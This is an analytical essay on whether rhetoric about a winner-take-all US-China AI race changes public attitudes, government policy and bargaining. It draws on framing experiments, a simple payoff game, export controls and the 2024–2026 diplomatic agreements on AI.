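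The symbolic sacrifice had the opposite effect. Among settlers with sacred values, it cut the odds of intense support for a violent response to a quarter of what they were with the basic deal. Among Palestinian students, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. The sacrifice didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so it must have reduced their hostility by some means other than easing the commitment problem.

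The deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured anger and support for violence, so a person who became less angry might still have rejected the deal. They also studied people who already held sacred values rather than trying to create such values, so we don't know from this work whether a politician could make something sacred just by calling it sacred.

A technology can apparently become a sacred value. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Scott Atran writes that material offers also backfired over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which originally had no clear religious meaning. If Chinese citizens came to see developing AI as a national right in the same way, Amodei's offer to share its benefits in return for giving up the contest could make them angrier, though there is no evidence here that they do see it that way. Fear that a rival will dominate isn't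 a sacred value, since a government that only wants safety should welcome anything that makes it safer.

### The name of the game

In the laboratory, researchers can change a game's name and keep everything else the same. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had 48 American college students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma called either the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. They did the same with 40 Israeli trainee pilots, using Hebrew names. In both groups, people cooperated significantly more under the community name. The researchers could not predict who would cooperate from peers' or instructors' opinions of who was cooperative.

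The name might have made people care more about their partner, made them want to look generous, or helped them predict what their partner would do. Tore Ellingsen and three colleagues (2012) designed experiments to separate these explanations. Mollerstrom, one of the four, included the work in her doctoral thesis.

Their main experiment involved 448 students in Stockholm, who each chose once whether to cooperate with another player. If both players cooperated, each got 50 Swedish kronor, and if neither did, each got 20. If only one did, that player got 5 and the other got 80. The share who cooperated was 26.4 per cent when the researchers called this the Stock Market Game and 44.9 per cent when they called it the Community Game.

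The effect almost disappeared when a computer chose the other player's move and that player knew nothing about the game. Cooperation was 26.8 per cent under the stock market name and 28.7 per cent under the community name. To test whether people wanted to look generous, the researchers ran a version in which the other player could see the first player's choice but still couldn't choose a move. The name again had no significant effect among the 137 students who made the choice.

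Finally, Mollerstrom and her colleagues had 272 students play in turn. The second player said in advance how they would respond to each possible move by the first, so they didn't have to guess what the first player would do. The game's name no longer had a significant effect on either player's choices. If calling the game a community had made people more generous, it should have made the second player more willing to return a favour. The researchers conclude that names work mainly by changing what people expect of each other.

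A player's expectations about her partner can change her choice. Suppose she would feel so guilty about cheating a cooperative partner that the 80 kronor would be worth only 20 to her. Defecting is then worth 20 whatever her partner does. If q is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 50q + 5(1 − q), which is more than 20 when q is above one third. A name that raises her estimate of q from 30 to 40 per cent would therefore make her cooperate without changing what she wants.

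Her feelings have turned a prisoner's dilemma into what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. If the United States and China are also in a trust dilemma, race talk could do harm by persuading each that the other won't hold back. Good evidence that the rival was holding back could then undo much of the harm, even after years of speeches. But if race talk had made a government want victory for its own sake, that government could keep racing even after seeing its rival stop.

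A promise isn't enough, though, because a country that pauses its AI training can start again the next day, whereas the students were responding to a move their partner could not take back. Even an observed promise would remove the need to guess only if it came with continuing inspection or a step that was hard to reverse.

The evidence for expectations is good but not conclusive. The students who took turns played in 2009, after the financial crisis, and Mollerstrom and her colleagues acknowledge that public anger at bankers might have changed what a stock market meant to those students. The researchers would have liked a single experiment that compared playing simultaneously with playing in turn. *Do People Care about Social Context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) reports that labels had no effect in a game where only one person decides, so that expectations of a partner can't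 matter.

Labels don't always push people in the same direction. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more to a group when the game was named after Wall Street, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's beliefs about each other. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed results. A word's effect seems to depend on what a particular audience associates with it. "Race" might make one official think of a rival who will do anything to win, and another of a contest with rules.

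### Testing race talk about AI

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the most direct test for a survey of Americans published in 2019, when AI was much less capable and few people had used a chatbot. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how they gave some respondents one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official.
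- An arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could raise that risk, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if America had to give up some of its advantages.

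Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The call to stay ahead of China and the article quoting Hawking changed little, although the Hawking article warned of the same war as the Musk one. On average people weakly agreed with both policies, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated. Many Americans evidently didn't think they had to choose between competing with China and cooperating with it.

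The experiment doesn't show that race talk is harmless. Before answering, everyone in it, including people who got no article, had read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe could therefore compare different messages about a race but had no group that hadn't just heard about one. The call to stay ahead also didn't include a claim that the winner would rule the world.

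Few newer experiments address the question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China, in which people chose between proposed AI rules. The researchers varied details such as whether the rules were national or international, but they introduced each topic with a balanced account of benefits and risks and didn't test talk of a race. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) uses a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries to examine whether people judge military AI as a kind of AI or as a kind of military force. The answer matters for race talk because a speaker who calls AI a weapon may be appealing to views about war that people formed long before they heard of AI.

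Opinion polls are more plentiful. RAND asked people to rate the importance of leadership from 0 to 10 and concluded, in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race for dominance. But in an April 2026 survey covered by Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, pollsters made voters choose, and most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Safeguards were also more popular than leading China in technology in a poll reported by Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. A coalition of creative organisations that want limits on AI paid for that poll.

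These results are compatible, since people can want their country to lead without accepting every sacrifice to get there. They suggest that support for leadership looks firmer when nobody mentions what people might have to give up for it. But the pollsters asked different people at different times, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the wording. Falling behind China is also a much milder loss than being "enslaved", as Vance put it, and voters who believed they faced enslavement might choose differently.

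### Would leaders react in the same way?

Leaders know more than most survey respondents, and that may protect them from some kinds of rhetoric. SCCEI's *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity* describes an experiment with 1,890 Chinese internet users. Reminders of past foreign domination made people more suspicious of foreign governments and more likely to think that foreigners wanted to slow China's rise, but people with a college degree showed no such effect. Most senior officials have degrees, but they have also spent their careers hearing colleagues talk about rivals, which is far more exposure than a paragraph in a survey.

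Expertise may not help people foresee a label's effect. In the study by Liberman and colleagues, the trainee pilots expected more cooperation under the community name, but their flight instructors didn't foresee any difference. American students who predicted the results of the game without playing it also underestimated the effect. A government's advisers are often in the instructors' position, trying to predict how people in another country will respond to words the advisers find unremarkable.

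In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod describe interviewing leaders in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to compare their responses with those of their publics. Ginges and colleagues quote two prominent figures who also cared about symbols. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said in 2006 that Israel should apologise for 1948, and "then we can talk" about the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, wanted Hamas to recognise Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state before making a deal. They may have meant it or been bargaining, and it is hard to tell which from an interview.

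A bigger difference is that leaders choose their own words, while the people in these experiments read descriptions assigned at random. Random assignment let the researchers measure the descriptions' effect. A president who talks about winning the AI race may believe it, or may have found that such talk gets budgets passed. An experiment on listeners can't show which is true, or whether the president would stop talking that way if a good deal became available.

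Leaders who aren't swayed by rhetoric still have to deal with people who are, and small effects on public opinion can have large political consequences. Ginges and colleagues point to the 2006 Palestinian election, in which Hamas beat Fatah by 44 per cent to 41 and won 57 per cent of the seats. A shift of a few points in support for a compromise could have changed who governed. It is much less clear how often leaders feel pressure from the public between elections, or in countries like China without competitive elections. *The Causes and Consequences of Territorial Nationalism* (Zhou, 2024) says the public's power to constrain leaders remains unclear even in territorial disputes, which scholars have studied for far longer than disputes over AI.

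## Could talk of a winner-take-all AI race make itself true?

Race talk could change what governments do even if voters have little influence over them. A government that hears its rival is racing may start racing too, which would make the claim true even if it was false at first. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named this pattern, in which people who hold a false belief about a situation act in a way that makes it true.

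Merton imagined a bank that is sound until, one day in 1932, a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because it can't repay everyone at once. Anyone who spread the rumour can then point to the closed bank as proof. Merton also mentions two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause one.

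Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tests for a self-fulfilling prophecy by asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. When a bank fails after a rumour that it is in trouble, the rumour caused the failure only if the bank would have survived had depositors trusted it. Otherwise, the depositors had just noticed the problem early. Biggs also requires that some of the people involved mistake the outcome for proof that the belief was right from the start. British drivers keep left because they expect each other to, but they all know this, so he doesn't count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

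People who describe a winner-take-all AI race predict that the United States and China will race to build the most powerful AI, and that the winner will dominate everyone else. The first prediction could come true without the second. Governments can make the race real just by joining it, but whether the winner would dominate also depends on the technology and on how well rivals can keep up.

### Was China racing to begin with?

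Sam Altman of OpenAI seems to have been wrong when he told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to Transformer, which takes the story from the New Yorker.

China did announce a large ambition that year, in its New Generation AI Development Plan. Transformer summarises the goal as becoming "a world leader" in AI by 2030, while CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) uses "the global leader". Only the second phrase implies that there can be just one leader. Chinese has no articles, so translators have some room to choose, and an American who read "the global leader" would naturally have seen a race.

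Later Chinese plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the most comprehensive blueprint for the national strategy, aims to spread AI through many industries, above all to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this doesn't commit China to any particular approach. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so Chinese planners could mean software with many uses when American officials take them to mean AI that outthinks people.

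In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of race talk separately from those of an actual race. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, because research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and countries such as China had announced ambitious goals. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, later took a harder line. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he says American companies are the ones racing to AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* adds that these companies are mainly racing each other.

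Some evidence also suggests that China is racing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Zhu Songchun runs a Beijing institute for general AI, although he doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, which he thinks would need a body. *The three main doctrines* cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, acknowledge an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

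Chinese companies have spent much less than American ones on trying to build AGI. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when Transformer compared the figures, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government also hadn't pooled the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state AGI project. But the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, so Chinese labs may have wanted to spend more but been unable to buy the chips. A government with a secret AGI project would also be unlikely to describe it in a five-year plan.

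On this evidence, China wanted from the start to be among the leaders in AI, but its government was probably not racing to AGI to dominate the world, at least for the first several years. Nobody outside Beijing can be sure, but Biggs's version of the theory doesn't require certainty. He gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. There may be no fact about whether the crowd was peaceful beforehand, but the theory still applies if people would have gone home had the police shown restraint.

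### How one believer can start a race

A simple game shows how a belief about the prize could start a race. Two states each choose whether to race for the most powerful AI or hold back. The numbers are invented. Each is a state's payoff, given its own choice and its rival's.

| | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 1 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

If both states hold back, each gets 10. Mutual restraint is stable because a state that races alone gets only 8. A race is also stable, because a state whose rival is racing gets 4 by racing and only 1 by holding back. This is a trust dilemma of the kind Katzke and Futerman describe. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q + 1(1 − q) and racing is worth 8q + 4(1 − q), so a state should hold back if q is above 0.6.

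Suppose speeches about ruling the world persuade both governments that racing alone would be worth 15. Racing is now better for each government whatever its rival does, because it gets 15 instead of 10 if the rival holds back, and 4 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both race and get 4 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back.

Race talk can do harm well before it becomes that persuasive. If a state values racing alone at V, where V is less than 10, it should hold back only if q, its confidence that its rival will hold back, is above 3/(13 − V). When V rises from 8 to 9, the confidence it needs rises from 60 to 75 per cent. At 10, even certainty that its rival will hold back gives it no reason to prefer holding back.

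Only one state needs to believe the rhetoric for both to race. If state A thinks racing alone would be worth 15 and state B still thinks it would be worth 8, A will race whatever B does. Once B knows this, it can get 1 by holding back or 4 by racing, so it races too. A may then conclude that B wanted to win all along, which is the misunderstanding Biggs requires.

A and B could both end up racing even if neither believes in the larger prize. B will race unless it is at least 60 per cent confident that A will hold back, and it can't be that confident if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that A believes in the prize. A politician can create that suspicion with a speech meant only to get a budget passed.

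In each of these cases, both states end up racing for a prize that may never have existed. Because both race, neither finds out what it would have gained by racing alone.

Among other simplifications, the two states in this game choose only once, whereas real governments can watch each other and change course. The result also depends on both states valuing mutual restraint more than victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, which would be plausible if their preferences looked like those in the table. But a government that already valued victory at 15 would race even without winner-take-all rhetoric.

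### Contracts, rules and the China argument

American technology companies have used the race story for years to win contracts and resist regulation. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2026) traces this history, and a companion article in Transformer gives many of the details. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

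Defence contractors used a similar argument to call for more spending. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country quickest to bring new technology into war-fighting "wins". Scale got a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in the same period. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

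In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to warn Californians that a state bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have made companies safety-test powerful models before releasing them. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and gave beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright rules on training data. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer it is an open secret in Washington that you can get anything done if you "attach the word China" to it.

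Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the anti-regulation version of this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. This version holds that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. Abiri thinks it fails even as a way to win. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, so he expects that a country that drops its rules won't keep its advantage for long. He also argues that this reasoning has reduced international coordination to declarations of principle.

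Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, think race talk could help cause the defeat it warns about. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used a supposed arms race to justify putting AI into military systems before it meets established safety standards. An enemy could exploit flaws in those systems, leaving American forces weaker than if they had moved more slowly. They point out that engineers didn't abandon such standards during the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the first atomic bombs, later proposed strict limits on the risk of death from nuclear power. The comparison is imperfect, because Starr's limits were for power stations and Khlaaf and Myers West are mostly concerned with weapons and defence systems.

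This is good evidence that companies use the story, but weaker evidence that it gets them what they want. The Pentagon would probably have wanted more AI after ChatGPT appeared, regardless of what contractors told Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said America needed to avoid losing the race to China, but the ban never became law. Companies also use the story to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. But both positions are plans for beating China, and neither easily leads to the idea that the two countries should hold back together.

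None of this requires anyone to lie. Biggs imagines several homeopaths selling a useless remedy. Patients feel better if the homeopath seems to believe in it, so the sincere ones thrive while their more cautious colleagues go out of business. Similarly, a founder who is truly afraid of China may raise more money than one who has doubts. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and Transformer reports that the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

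### What happens to a politician who wants to cooperate?

Race talk can make it politically risky to propose working with China. After Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation on a panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that lawmakers such as Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. A president who had promised to win an AI race, which Sanders never did, would be an easier target.

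Essays in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, make a broader version of this point. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the essays warn that the arms-race description can make itself true by narrowing political choices, and that this matters more than whether it is accurate.

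American leaders have kept some choices open by changing what they mean by winning. Under President Biden, many officials came to think that winning meant reaching AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and his colleague David Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology. The new officials could drop the goal of reaching AGI first and still promise to win, but it would be much harder for them to say that there is no race.

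### Shutting the other side out

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Transformer attributes this partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Some of the officials involved had thought about advanced AI for years, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. But the administration imposed the controls a month before ChatGPT came out, and by Transformer's own account, the idea of a decisive strategic advantage became popular in Washington policy circles only after ChatGPT's release. Belief in a winner-take-all prize may therefore better explain why officials later built their whole strategy around chips than why they first imposed the controls.

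How far a government needs to extend its controls depends on the kind of contest it thinks it is in. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* contrasts a military race with an economic one, which would be more like a scramble for oil. A government preparing for a war fought with AI has reason to withhold its best systems even from neutral countries, which might smuggle chips to its enemy or fail to stop spies.

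Export controls can make holding back riskier even if nobody believes in a larger prize. A state that holds back while its rival races can get by reasonably well if the rival keeps selling it chips and services, but it is in more danger if the rival might cut it off. Suppose this threat lowers the payoff from holding back alone from 1 to −2. A state now has to be 75 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before it should do the same, up from 60 per cent, although the payoff from racing alone is still only 8.

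China has responded by trying to depend less on American technology. An August 2025 commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes the Chinese government summoning Nvidia to explain a suspected capability in its chips, which Nvidia denied they had. The commentary predicts that China will ban buying the chips for government and defence, and push harder for a Chinese supply of everything from software to silicon. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

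Each government can regard its own part in this as defensive. Merton mocked the habit of judging the same conduct differently depending on who does it: "I am firm, Thou art obstinate, He is pigheaded." An American official may see chip controls as a precaution and Chinese self-sufficiency as a bid for dominance, and a Chinese official can easily see them the other way round.

The controls may nonetheless make it less likely that one country will win everything. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2025), Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. If China ends up with its own chips and models, the United States will lose one of its main ways of holding China back. Merton used the term "suicidal prophecy" for a forecast that causes people to prevent it. Talk of a winner-take-all race could thus make the race real while making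 a single winner less likely. In the short run, however, it could make a single winner more likely, since losing access to American chips might put Chinese labs further behind.

Once chip export controls exist, almost any Chinese success can seem to confirm the story of a winner-take-all race. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks said the model showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to cancel the order. The chip restrictions might also have pushed Chinese engineers to do more with less computing power, in which case American policy had helped produce the competitor Sacks was citing.

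### Would rivalry have produced the same policies?

The United States and China might have done much of this even if nobody had claimed that the leader in AI would rule the world. Kreps and colleagues expect the AGI race to intensify amid a wider strategic competition. The two countries are at odds over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Armed forces also have ordinary uses for AI, such as finding software flaws in an enemy's systems. A government that thinks it may have to fight a rival has reason to stop selling it useful equipment, even if it doesn't expect AI to bring permanent dominance.

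People who are unsure whether a claim is true may act as if they believed it. Biggs points out that depositors who doubt a rumour about their bank still have good reason to withdraw their money, because a needless withdrawal costs little and they could lose everything by waiting. An official who is unsure whether China is racing might reason the same way. Race talk strengthens this reasoning by making waiting look riskier, but waiting would carry some risk even without such talk.

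Research on real bank runs also gives some support to the view that talk matters less than the underlying situation. Biggs reviews studies of American banks in the 1930s, including studies of the 1932 Chicago panic, where he places Merton's parable. The banks that failed had been weaker beforehand than those that survived. Runs forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals but seldom destroyed them, because large depositors had better information and kept their confidence. By analogy, race talk might have done little lasting damage if relations between Washington and Beijing had been good. The counterparts of the large depositors would be people who know the other country well and have a stake in staying calm, such as scientists with colleagues on both sides. Travel warnings and secrecy leave fewer of them able to help.

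But rivalry doesn't fully explain policy. Rendall and colleagues observe that the two countries haven't yet matched the secrecy and technology control of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. If the rivalry dictated American policy, we would expect it to be steadier.

The 2025 change of government is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. The rivalry continued, but several of the incoming officials thought AGI was further off, and they were more willing than Biden's to sell chips to China. This suggests that beliefs about the prize affect policy. But the new officials also had close ties to a different group of companies and investors, whose interests might explain both the beliefs and the policy.

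Comparing AI with other technologies would help separate the effects of rivalry from those of race talk. If the United States has placed equally strict controls on technologies that matter as much to its armed forces but that nobody describes as winner-take-all, rivalry is probably enough to explain the controls on AI. If the controls on AI are much stricter, race talk becomes a more plausible cause. The timing of American policy is less informative. Race talk peaked as a share of AI news in 2015, seven years before the first big chip controls, so it could have contributed to them, but the long gap makes the connection less obvious.

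Merton tested his theory by looking at what happened when people stopped acting on a belief. White trade unionists of his time kept Black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers. In industries where unions had since admitted Black workers, Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared. Merton concluded that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking.

A similar test for AI would be to restore China's access to some American technology and see whether China stopped trying to replace it. Selling China more advanced chips could serve as that test only if China believed the sales would continue. If it kept building its own chips anyway, the rivalry might always have had deeper causes than the rhetoric, but it's equally possible that Chinese leaders had learned from the earlier controls never to rely on an American supplier again.

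Records of what Chinese officials wrote to one another would be better evidence. If they started planning for AGI because of American speeches and essays about dominance, the talk helped to create the race. If they were reacting to losing access to chips, American policy helped to create it, and historians would have to ask how much the talk had influenced that policy. If they were already planning for an AGI race before both the talk and the loss of chips, Americans had described a real race, even if they had little evidence for it at the time.

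## Have governments that talk this way stopped bargaining over AI?

The United States and China have kept negotiating over AI. Their leaders reached an understanding about it in 2024 and several more in 2026, and Washington has agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to Chinese customers. If winner-take-all rhetoric had made AI an indivisible stake, the governments using that rhetoric should have refused to do any of this. But some agreements about AI don't affect who leads, so how much this shows depends on what the two sides were negotiating over.

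### From Lima to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their published accounts of the meeting. Until the meeting, China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months (GZERO Media, *China says no to AI powered nukes*).

Neither side gave up much. A month earlier, Biden had barred his own government from using AI to get around its procedures for launching nuclear weapons. The Edge Singapore reported that his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had been about to hand its weapons over to AI. Sullivan valued the statement as a sign that the two countries could manage risks together while competing. Biden's officials, many of whom wanted to reach AGI first, evidently didn't think that a race with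 one winner ruled out every agreement with their rival.

Little happened for more than a year after that. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Xi met President Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but the two leaders didn't discuss it in depth. No further talks had followed by May 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. It urged Trump to start by reaffirming human control of nuclear weapons.

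Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University (2026) said the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as uncertain. The more concrete results were in trade, but even there the two governments' accounts differed. Both announced that China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft, but only China added that the United States would guarantee a supply of engines and parts in return, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Loose and mismatched wording seems common in deals between these two governments, so it isn't by itself a sign that AI is unusually hard to bargain over.

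The two sides next discussed AI in September, during a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had met once before on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government published a list of results. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, in which AI is seventh of eight items.

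The two lists nearly match on AI. Both include a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China called it the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as super intelligence, though if they did, China dropped the term within a day.

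Neither government said publicly what would count as an incident, who would staff the channel, or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two months later. The two countries' armed forces promised to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

Xi told Trump during the visit that their countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump approved the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

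Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides, at their next meeting, to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account covered their discussion of AI in one line, which called on the countries to coordinate, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, doubts that this is reassuring. On the same day, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges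 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Bessent gave a fuller account on television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's one-line account didn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

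### What the promises would require

A promise is better evidence of bargaining if it is specific, if somebody can check it, and if keeping it costs something.

| Promise | In both governments' published accounts? | What could the other side check? | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions (2024) | Yes | Almost nothing | Small, since neither planned otherwise |
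| Regular dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Yes | Whether officials turn up | Very small |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Yes | Whether anyone answers, but not whether the other side reports everything | Some loss of secrecy |
| Human involvement in major military actions (November 2026) | No | Almost nothing | Slower decisions, if read strictly |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | No | Nothing yet | Unknown |

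The promise about military actions could require the greatest sacrifice. If Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is right that "speed wins", an army that waits for a person to approve each major action could lose to one that doesn't. A government that believed this would be unlikely to make the promise casually, with no way to detect cheating.

But a loose version of the promise is easy to satisfy. American forces used AI more extensively in the war with Iran than in any earlier war, according to the South China Morning Post. One of their systems, Palantir's Maven, analysed data from many sources and recommended operations. A commander who quickly approves such a recommendation has been "involved" in the decision. On this reading, the promise may allow everything the armed forces already do.

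The incident channel is more useful, because each government could mistake the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. But a government that reports an accident promptly may have to reveal what its systems can do, and it might prefer to stay silent if the accident happened in a secret project. Without an agreed list of incidents to report, the other side couldn't call that silence a breach.

None of these promises divides the prize, and a government could accept all of them while believing that the leader in AI will rule the world. Two states in a winner-take-all race still have reason to avoid a war that neither intended. In Fearon's 100-dollar example, cutting each side's cost of fighting from 20 dollars to 15 would shrink the bargaining range from 40 dollars to 30. Similarly, a channel that makes racing safer could slightly weaken the case for a deal to stop racing. But the channel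 might also make such a deal easier to reach by giving officials practice in trusting each other, which Fearon's simple model leaves out.

The talks refute only the crudest version of the theory, in which a government that promises to win will not negotiate about AI at all. A harder test is whether such a government would trade away some of its lead.

### Selling chips to a rival

The United States has come closest to this with its chip sales, because AI chips are part of what makes a country capable in AI. Nvidia designed the H20, a relatively weak chip, to comply with American export limits on China. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 but allowed it again that summer, on condition that Nvidia give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25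 per cent. He held back Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell line, but the decision was still a turning point for a policy that several administrations had followed, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

It's hard to see why a government convinced that AI decides everything would accept those terms. Suppose Nvidia sold China $20 billion worth of H200s, which would bring the US government $5 billion. If winning the AI race were worth $30 trillion to the United States, roughly what its economy produces in a year, $5 billion would make up for a drop of about 1 in 6,000 in its chance of winning. Counting the whole $20 billion as a gain to the country raises that to only 1 in 1,500. Anyone who expected permanent dominance would value winning much more and demand a correspondingly higher price.

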